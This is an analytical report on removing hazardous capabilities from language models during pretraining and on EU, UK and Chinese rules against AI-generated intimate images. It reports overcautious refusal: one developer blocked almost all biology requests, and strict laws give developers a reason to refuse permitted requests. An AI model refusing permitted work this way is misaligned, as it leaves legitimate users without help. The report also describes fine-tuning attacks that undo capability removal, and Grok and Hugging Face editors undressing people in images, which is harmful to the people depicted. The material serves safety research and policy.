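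Li and colleagues trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean text plus posts from the forum 4chan, which made up as much as 25% of the data. Models trained on more toxic posts detected toxicity better, and simple probes on their internal vectors were more accurate. Without further treatment, these models also generated more toxic text. But when the researchers steered the models away from the toxic direction during generation, those trained on a moderate amount of toxic text produced less toxic text than those trained on none. With strong steering, this benefit reversed as the share of toxic posts grew.

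Rathi and Radford found the opposite for medicine. They fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary instructions. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, but didn't refuse ordinary instructions noticeably more often. The model trained with loss masking did about as well as the unfiltered one.

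Their explanation is that the two tasks require a model to recognise different things. Insults mostly use ordinary words, so a model trained on clean text has seen the words but not their use as insults. Much medical vocabulary is new to a filtered model, which can learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. Probes on the models' internal vectors support this. The filtered models could tell medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as the unfiltered model could, but were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse medical questions in general, but would have trouble getting it to apply different rules to different parts of medicine.

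This is plausible but probably incomplete, because document filtering removed the same subject, and the resulting model refused ordinary instructions almost as often as health questions. That model had seen scattered medical tokens in the pages that passed the filter, which may have made it worse at distinguishing familiar material from unfamiliar. Both toxicity experiments also worked with whole documents, so some of the difference may come from how precisely the researchers filtered rather than from the subject.

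### Training against the removed text

Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, adds suppression to filtering. The developer first removes the most strongly medical documents, up to 20% of all tokens. The most strongly medical quarter of the removed text becomes the forget set. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, the program takes one step of gradient ascent on the forget set, which lowers the probability that the model assigns to medical text.

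Gradient ascent usually ruins a model that has finished training, but here ordinary training continues between the ascent steps and can repair damage to the model's performance on other subjects. Glarou and Jaggi tried six other suppression losses, and none gave a better trade-off.

Training programs keep running averages of recent updates to help decide the next one. In a model of 113 million parameters, the loss on biology papers rose by 25.60 when ordinary training and suppression shared these averages, but by only 0.57 when each had its own. Medicine was equally hard to restore in both cases.

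To attack each model, the researchers fine-tuned it on PubMed medical papers until it predicted other PubMed papers as well as an unfiltered model did. For the models with 1.03 billion parameters, this took 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million after DETER, about 20 times as many.

DETER raised the loss on general web text by only 0.01 compared with the unfiltered model. The drop in capability was clearer on test questions, where Glarou and Jaggi measured task loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. DETER raised task loss by 4.09 on medical questions, 0.59 on biology questions, and 0.16 on questions about other subjects. An increase of 4.09 multiplies the probability by about 0.017, and an increase of 0.59 multiplies it by about 0.55.

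Most of the increase in biology task loss came from the filter, which raised it by 0.44 on its own, while suppression added 0.15. Token filtering raised the loss by 1.01 and was much easier to undo than DETER; undoing it took 0.23 million tokens. These figures come from one pretraining run per method, so some smaller differences may be due to chance.

The advantage over filtering alone grew from 3-fold at 113 million parameters to 20-fold at 1.03 billion, which Glarou and Jaggi regard as favourable scaling. But larger models also train on more text. At roughly 20 training tokens per parameter, undoing DETER took about 0.017% as many tokens as pretraining for the smallest model and 0.010% for the largest. The number of tokens needed to undo DETER therefore rose with model size, but more slowly than the number used in pretraining.

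Two million tokens is also very little text, perhaps a few hundred papers. An attacker who can obtain a few million tokens of good text can probably obtain tens of millions. When the researchers continued the attack to 0.08% of pretraining, DETER no longer had an advantage over token filtering on medical questions.

### Why was filtering alone so easy to undo?

In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering held up well against fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, while in the DETER experiment 100,000 tokens were enough to undo it. These results are compatible because the experiments differed in what they removed, how they measured recovery, and model size.

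*Deep Ignorance* removed specialist knowledge about biological threats, which appears in few documents. Medicine is a much broader subject, and its vocabulary is spread across most of the web pages in the training data. A document filter that removes 20% of the tokens still leaves a lot of medical text in the data, so an attacker has less to teach the model.

How each study measured recovery probably matters more. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether the models could answer questions, which requires particular facts. Glarou and Jaggi tested how well the models predicted PubMed papers after fine-tuning on other PubMed papers. A model can improve at this by learning the papers' standard sections, abbreviations and phrasing before it learns much medicine. Their results support this explanation, since a model that had recovered on PubMed text could still be worse than the unfiltered model at medical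 questions.

The target was also lower, because an attacker only had to match an unfiltered model with about a billion parameters, trained on some 20 billion tokens of web pages. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens, so an attacker had to restore far more knowledge to match the unfiltered version. Nobody has yet run both tests on the same models, which would show how much each difference contributes.

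The choice of measure also affects how the methods compare. At 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford needed 13 times as many tokens to undo token removal as to undo RMU. In Glarou and Jaggi's DETER experiment, undoing token filtering took only about 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. One reason may be that they applied RMU to a model already trained on filtered data, which gave RMU an advantage.

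### Keeping the knowledge for approved users

Better filters cannot reduce the capability lost in the removed field, but a developer can give different users different models. Training a separate model for each group of users would be extremely expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which produce many versions of a model from one training run.

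Each layer of the model has a large core and several small modules, one for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is

h_out = E_core(h_in) + Σ m_i · E_i(h_in)

where E_i is the module for subject i, and m_i is 1 if the developer switches that module on and 0 otherwise. During training, a text about virology always changes the virology module and changes the shared weights only some of the time, so the module absorbs most of the subject, as the reserved weights do in SGTM. A hosted service can switch the module on for a verified vaccine researcher and off for everyone else. For an open-weight release, the developer can delete it, though legitimate users then lose the subject as well.

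SGTM separates only one subject in this way. With four modules, GRAM offers 2⁴ = 16 combinations, which would otherwise take 16 training runs.

Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on an 800-million-parameter model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. They measured performance in each subject with a compute ratio, the share of ordinary training an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. GRAM's results were close to those of separately filtered models on general text, on the subjects it was meant to keep and on those it was meant to lose. Switching on all four modules together didn't reduce its performance in virology. Another method adds a small adapter for each subject to a model trained only on general text, and takes about as much computation to train. It worked about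 as well as GRAM until the researchers combined several adapters, which generally made it worse.

GRAM had its clearest advantage when half of the training text had no labels. Its compute ratio on the removed subjects was then 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters (lower is better). Even at 0.60, the model had learned as much about those subjects as an ordinary model does in 60% of its training. A developer with incomplete labels would therefore leave much of that knowledge in the model.

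With full labels, GRAM resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, but the attack used only about 0.5 million tokens. Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to partly restore the knowledge. They also didn't test the effect of training the finished model to follow instructions or refuse requests, which every commercial developer does and which could spread the knowledge beyond its module.

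### Gating inside one set of weights

GRAM has to be part of the original training. Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (*Capability-Gated Language Models*, 2026) tried to get similar control in two existing models, Qwen3-1.7B and SmolLM2-1.7B, with a much shorter round of additional training.

The researchers rewrote many of the model's weight matrices as products, W ≈ B · A, whose components have a fixed order. At level r, the model uses only the first r components. Qwen3-1.7B had 84 places to set a level, each with ten options, giving 10⁸⁴ possible configurations. A search program then looked for configurations that lowered scores on the biology, chemistry or cybersecurity questions of the WMDP benchmark while preserving other abilities. Each user's account would determine which configuration is used to answer their requests.

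Searching so many configurations makes it easy to find one that looks good by luck. Vanagas and colleagues therefore split every test in two, searched with one half and measured the result on the other. On the second half, the selected configurations removed at most half as much hazardous knowledge as they had seemed to on the first. They also damaged performance in college biology, chemistry and computer science, where the first half had shown little or no damage. Any developer who tunes a removal method and reports results on the same questions could be overstating the removal and understating the damage in the same way.

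They allowed the model's perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, to rise by at most 10%. No configuration that restricted cybersecurity met this limit. The closest one raised perplexity by 12% and did not lower the cybersecurity score on the second half of the questions.

Two restrictions can also do damage together that neither does alone. Suppose the correct answer to a history question leads the next best answer by 1.0 in the model's scores, and each restriction reduces this lead by 0.6. The model still answers correctly under either restriction alone, with a lead of 0.4, but gets the question wrong under both because the lead falls to −0.2. Vanagas and colleagues found that the model answered 3 of 92 questions correctly under either restriction alone but not under both. Restricting both biology and chemistry raised perplexity by 18%.

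Vanagas and colleagues prove that there is no general limit to this kind of loss, so a developer has to test each combination in use. Ten restrictions can form 1,013 combinations of two or more. Hazardous knowledge generally stayed suppressed when they combined restrictions, so the problem is mainly that the model becomes less useful. The method offers no protection against someone who can change the weights, and they claim only that it works when users send requests to a hosted model.

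### How do the methods compare?

The table shows the increase in task loss for Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, compared with an unfiltered model. Lower numbers are better for unrelated tasks and the neighbouring field. Inside the removed field, a higher number means that removal was more thorough and that legitimate users lose more capability. GRAM and capability gating have no figures on the same scale. A dash means there is no separate result.

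| Method | Model size (parameters) | Unrelated tasks | Neighbouring field | Inside the removed field | Tamper resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.03 billion | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Token filtering | 1.03 billion | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million tokens |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 1.03 billion | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million tokens |
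| DETER | 1.03 billion | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million tokens |
| GRAM | 50 million to 5 billion | Close to filtering | – | Approved users keep it; others lose about as much as with filtering | Similar to filtering in a small attack |
| Capability gating | 1.7 billion | Less fluent, especially with several restrictions | Some loss, more with several restrictions | Approved users keep it; no usable restriction for cybersecurity | None |

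DETER has the best combination of thorough removal and tamper resistance in this comparison, and it reduces the model's biology capability less than token filtering or RMU. Document filtering reduces biology capability the least but also leaves the most medical knowledge in the model. A developer who runs a hosted service and mainly wants to preserve legitimate work would have more reason to choose GRAM, because tamper resistance matters less when users can't access the weights.

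All of this evidence comes from models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Rathi and Radford tested models up to 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues up to 5 billion. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion. Roland and colleagues also did only one run at each of their two largest sizes. Within these ranges, filtering removed more of the target subject as models grew, while general performance stayed close to normal. Nobody has published a test of whether this continues at commercial scale.

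## What do laws require, and how have public services performed?

A law against prohibited content can require a result, reasonable measures or a measured pass rate. If it requires a result, a single prohibited output breaks the law, however hard the developer tried to prevent it. Nobody can currently guarantee that a general image generator or chatbot will never produce one. If the law requires reasonable measures, a regulator or court has to judge what the developer did. A pass rate sets in advance how many test failures are allowed. The EU and the UK mainly require reasonable measures, while China sets pass rates.

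### The EU ban on intimate images without consent

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Commission's original proposal contained neither ban. National governments and the European Parliament added them in March 2026. Parliament approved the package in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban to the scandal over X's chatbot Grok.

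The ban sounds like a duty of result, but its conditions make it much narrower. The official text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, prohibits a provider from offering a system whose intended purpose is to generate the material, such as a "nudification" app. It also covers general tools, but only if both of these are true:

- The system's design or capabilities make the prohibited output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
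- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" that output and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The regulation's recitals, which explain how to read it, list data cleaning, refusal training, prompt and output filters, and abuse detection as possible safeguards. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the prohibited output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The EU therefore asks for reasonable measures but judges them partly by their results, so a developer that installs a filter must also show that it works. The standard will probably rise over time, because once one company shows that a filter can stop 99% of attempts, a rival whose filter stops 90% will find it harder to argue that its own is adequate.

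The regulation sets no acceptable failure rate, test set or number of attempts. If a generator produces a prohibited picture once in 10,000 tries, a patient user could reproduce the failure, but a regulator might not consider it a foreseeable outcome of the system's design. It is also unclear what counts as a significant technical modification. Leaving out a filter that comes with an open-weight model takes almost no effort, while fine-tuning an image generator usually takes under an hour. The Commission has published draft guidelines and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

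Deployers, who use a system rather than supply it, break the AI Act only if they use the system for the purpose of generating the material. A design studio that uses a badly protected image editor for advertisements is therefore not liable for the provider's missing safeguards. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who privately makes a fake nude of a classmate would usually face criminal law instead, which the Act leaves in place.

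The ban doesn't cover techniques. Nudification apps fill in parts of a picture using the same methods as ordinary photo editors, and under the recitals, providers may keep developing such capabilities. The recitals also exclude from the ban cartoonish depictions, nudes that show no identifiable person, and edits that don't expose more of the body, such as changing a background. A system intended for intimate images of real people must include a way to collect and demonstrate their consent.

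Testing a model for child sexual abuse material can itself be a crime. The recitals also say the ban should not stop authorities or testers from using a system to check compliance where national law provides a defence. This helps developers only in countries that provide one.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the EU's ban on AI nudification apps, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. A day later, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too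 little time to judge the law, but the operators of these sites won't add safeguards voluntarily, because the sites exist to produce the prohibited images.

### The UK's duty on platforms

The UK's Online Safety Act regulates the services on which people encounter illegal content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, describes its task as checking that online services take "appropriate steps" to keep their UK users safe. It examines platforms' systems and processes and can't order them to remove individual posts, according to Choose's *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes as Ofcom probes X*.

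A platform therefore does not automatically break the law by hosting one illegal picture. In principle, it could also break the law without hosting any, for example by never assessing the risk that they would appear. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater.

This is a duty to take reasonable measures, and it puts less weight on results than the EU's ban does. The EU looks at whether the image generator has adequate safeguards, while Ofcom looks at how the platform deals with the images that reach it. Both questions matter when the same service generates and publishes the images.

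### China's pass rates

TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, describes how providers should test public generative services. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, follows the same design. The standard is formally voluntary, but the authorities rely on this kind of test when deciding whether a public service may register.

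Under the 2024 document, a provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The provider also draws at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Reviewers also read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

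Under these rules, a model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. The rules also limit wrongful refusals, so a Chinese provider can't pass by having its model refuse everything. Neither the EU ban nor Ofcom's description of its task includes such a limit.

The tests are weak evidence of safety, though. A model that refuses only 93% of such questions on average would still pass a 300-question test about one time in ten. Providers also build their own question banks, so a pass is little evidence of how the model handles users who search for failures. The list of risks begins with political offences such as inciting people to subvert state power, so a high score partly measures how well the model censors.

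### What happened with Grok?

Grok is a chatbot developed by Elon Musk's company xAI and offered to users of his social network, X. Just before Christmas 2025, it gained a button that let users edit any picture on X, and complainants said some users partly or completely removed people's clothes with it, according to an AFP report in Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok*.

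Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that the episode produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That number is an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, not a regulator's finding. Courts and regulators decide whether a given picture meets the legal definition.

X initially held users responsible. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that in early January, X's safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. X also said it would permanently suspend offending accounts and report harmful outputs to the police. These measures may deter some people, but X can apply them only after the image has been made.

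Ofcom contacted X in early January and found its first answer unsatisfactory, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that within days, X said Grok would stop undressing real people in images wherever this is illegal. Ofcom called the change a "welcome development" on 15 January but continued its investigation, and the UK's data protection regulator opened its own, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. Musk complained that Grok's critics wanted an "excuse for censorship", according to BBC reporting cited in Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*.

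X announced the restriction about three weeks after launching the new button. It could move that quickly because it controlled the service, so it didn't have to retrain anything or update copies of the model on other people's computers. The restriction applies only in some countries, which suggests that it works outside the model, since removing the ability from the weights would affect every user of that model. If so, X could probably have had the same restriction in place when it launched the button.

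The announcement is X's own account and gives no failure rate for the restriction. Ofcom's questions may not produce one either, because they concern X's processes. In an October update, Ofcom (2026) said it had examined how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it, and how X decided what to do about those reports. The failure rate could be measured by sending Grok a thousand varied requests to undress someone and counting how many still succeed.

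By then, nine months after opening the investigation, Ofcom had gathered its evidence and was still deciding whether X had broken UK law over Grok's images. If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to think X did, it must issue a provisional view and let X respond before making a final decision.

Ofcom's investigation did find one fault. In certain circumstances, users could still reach pornography behind X's age check from accounts that hadn't been verified as belonging to adults. X has since changed its service. This safeguard existed but didn't work properly, which is a different problem from launching an image editor without an adequate restriction.

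The EU's investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create, was still open in early December. Vergnolle, who has studied X's three annual risk reports, says none of them assesses Grok. One report calls child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rates its spread as a "low risk item". If she is right, X met its reporting duty without assessing the tool that caused the trouble. X could argue that Grok didn't belong in those reports, and the Commission hasn't ruled on this.

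### Image editors with no safeguard to defeat

In *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the European nonprofit AI Forensics tested image editors on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing open-weight models. Hugging Face also hosts "Spaces", small web applications that let visitors use a model without downloading it. On 25 June 2026, AI Forensics identified the nine models behind the platform's highest-ranked image-editing Spaces. It gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person with one plainly worded request to undress them, and seven complied.

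The test used one request per model, so it doesn't measure how often each model complies, and the two that didn't might have done so on another try. The person in the picture didn't exist, so the results weren't intimate images of a real person. But nothing in the test indicated that the person was invented, so a model that complied will very probably also undress a real person in a photo.

AI Forensics also created its own Spaces and examined the requests people made. Of the requests it monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those, or about 61% of the total, were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Women were the target in 95% of cases, and 6.7% targeted a minor. This share of prohibited requests may not be typical of every editor on the platform, but it is far above the base rates at which most of a classifier's alarms are false. If 61% of requests are prohibited, a filter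 that misses a fifth of them and wrongly flags a tenth of the rest would still be right in more than nine out of ten alarms.

Only 3% of the Spaces that AI Forensics audited showed any evidence of output moderation. Unlike downloaded weights, a Space runs as an online service, so somebody can put a classifier between the model and the user. In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically detects Spaces capable of undressing people, and argued that the platform could use such a system.

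Hugging Face's policies already prohibit intimate images made without consent. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that when journalists previously asked about deepfake models on the platform, the company's head of communications said the team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and encouraged people to report it. Relying on reports makes sense for rare violations, but it makes less sense when the most prominent image-editing models comply with a simple request, because the platform could find them by trying them.

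The AI Forensics test took place before the EU ban applied. An editor that behaved the same way today would probably meet the ban's first condition, since the output is foreseeable and needs no technical modification. Its provider would then have to show that it had adequate safeguards elsewhere. It is less clear how far Hugging Face itself would be responsible for an application that a user built and uploaded.

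### Models beyond recall

Removing a model from a platform doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. The sharing platform CivitAI banned models that imitate real people after pressure from payment companies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face can delete those too, but anyone who kept the files can upload them again.

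In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied thousands of model variants that could produce deepfakes of identifiable people and were available to download from the two platforms. A safeguard in the original model offers little protection, because the maker of each variant trained the model further to reproduce a particular person's likeness. A likeness also has lawful uses, so a platform can't always tell from the file whether its maker intended abuse.

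Still, most people get these models from a small number of places. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found that a few models, including the Wan 2.x series, account for a disproportionate share of sexual AI video online, and that a few platforms distribute most of their variants. A regulator could therefore make these models harder to find, though not eliminate them, by acting against several companies. The Commission applied the same logic when it questioned app stores and search engines.

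The EU regulation partly accounts for this limit. Its recitals say that corrective measures should be reasonable for the particular system and the way its developer released it, with open-source releases as an example. A developer that publishes weights can improve its next version and warn users about a known weakness, but it can't be expected to repair millions of private copies. The state of the model at release therefore matters much more.

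### Should the law demand a result?

Supporters of stricter duties argue that victims need prevention. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said when the ban took effect that removing content after the harm is done is "not nearly enough". Deleting one copy of an intimate image can't undo its spread. A duty of result also leaves the choice of method to the developer, who knows the system best, and makes it harder to comply on paper alone. X's risk reports, as Vergnolle describes them, are an example of such paper compliance under a duty of process.

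The UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI both found that some leading models take far more time or money to break than others, probably because their developers invested more in safeguards. Companies that spend little on safeguards can evidently make their models harder to break, and a heavy fine would give them a reason to do so.

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI regulation or should enforce the rules it has. When the editing button appeared, the Digital Services Act already required X to assess its risks. If the Commission can't enforce that law in a case involving child abuse images, the most clearly illegal content, a stricter standard may not change much.

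The main objection to an absolute duty of result is that no general-purpose generator can meet it. A large service that failed only once in a million images could still break the law every day. Regulators would have to ignore most violations and choose whom to punish. An absolute duty would also fall hardest on developers who publish their weights, because they can't screen requests or suspend accounts. Some would stop publishing, and outsiders would lose the access that many experiments on weak safeguards depended on. The nudification sites could keep using models that people have already downloaded.

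A strict duty can also lead developers to block too much. If the law punishes prohibited images but not wrongful refusals, the easiest way to avoid penalties is to lower the filter's threshold. Suppose a service receives 10 million permitted requests a day involving swimwear, medical pictures or art. Raising its false positive rate from 0.1% to 1% would block another 90,000 of them a day, and the company would not be fined for any. Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests to Fable 5, which shows how far a developer may go when it fears allowing a harmful request much more than refusing a permitted one.

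This objection is weaker for intimate images than for biology, because someone who can't edit a beach photo loses much less than a vaccine researcher who can't get an answer. The EU regulation states that its bans interfere with freedom of expression but are proportionate, partly because they cover only realistic depictions of identifiable people and general tools need only reasonable and adequate safeguards. That seems a fair compromise for hosted services, provided the final guidelines explain how to measure "reliably".

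Exact filters are impossible, which is a good reason for such policies to set a maximum rate for each kind of error. China's rules show that a government can do this. But their pass marks count an insult and a serious crime as equal failures, and few European politicians would want to announce how many fake nudes of real women are acceptable. Without a number, each regulator will have to decide case by case how much failure to tolerate, and developers will learn the limit only when someone is fined.
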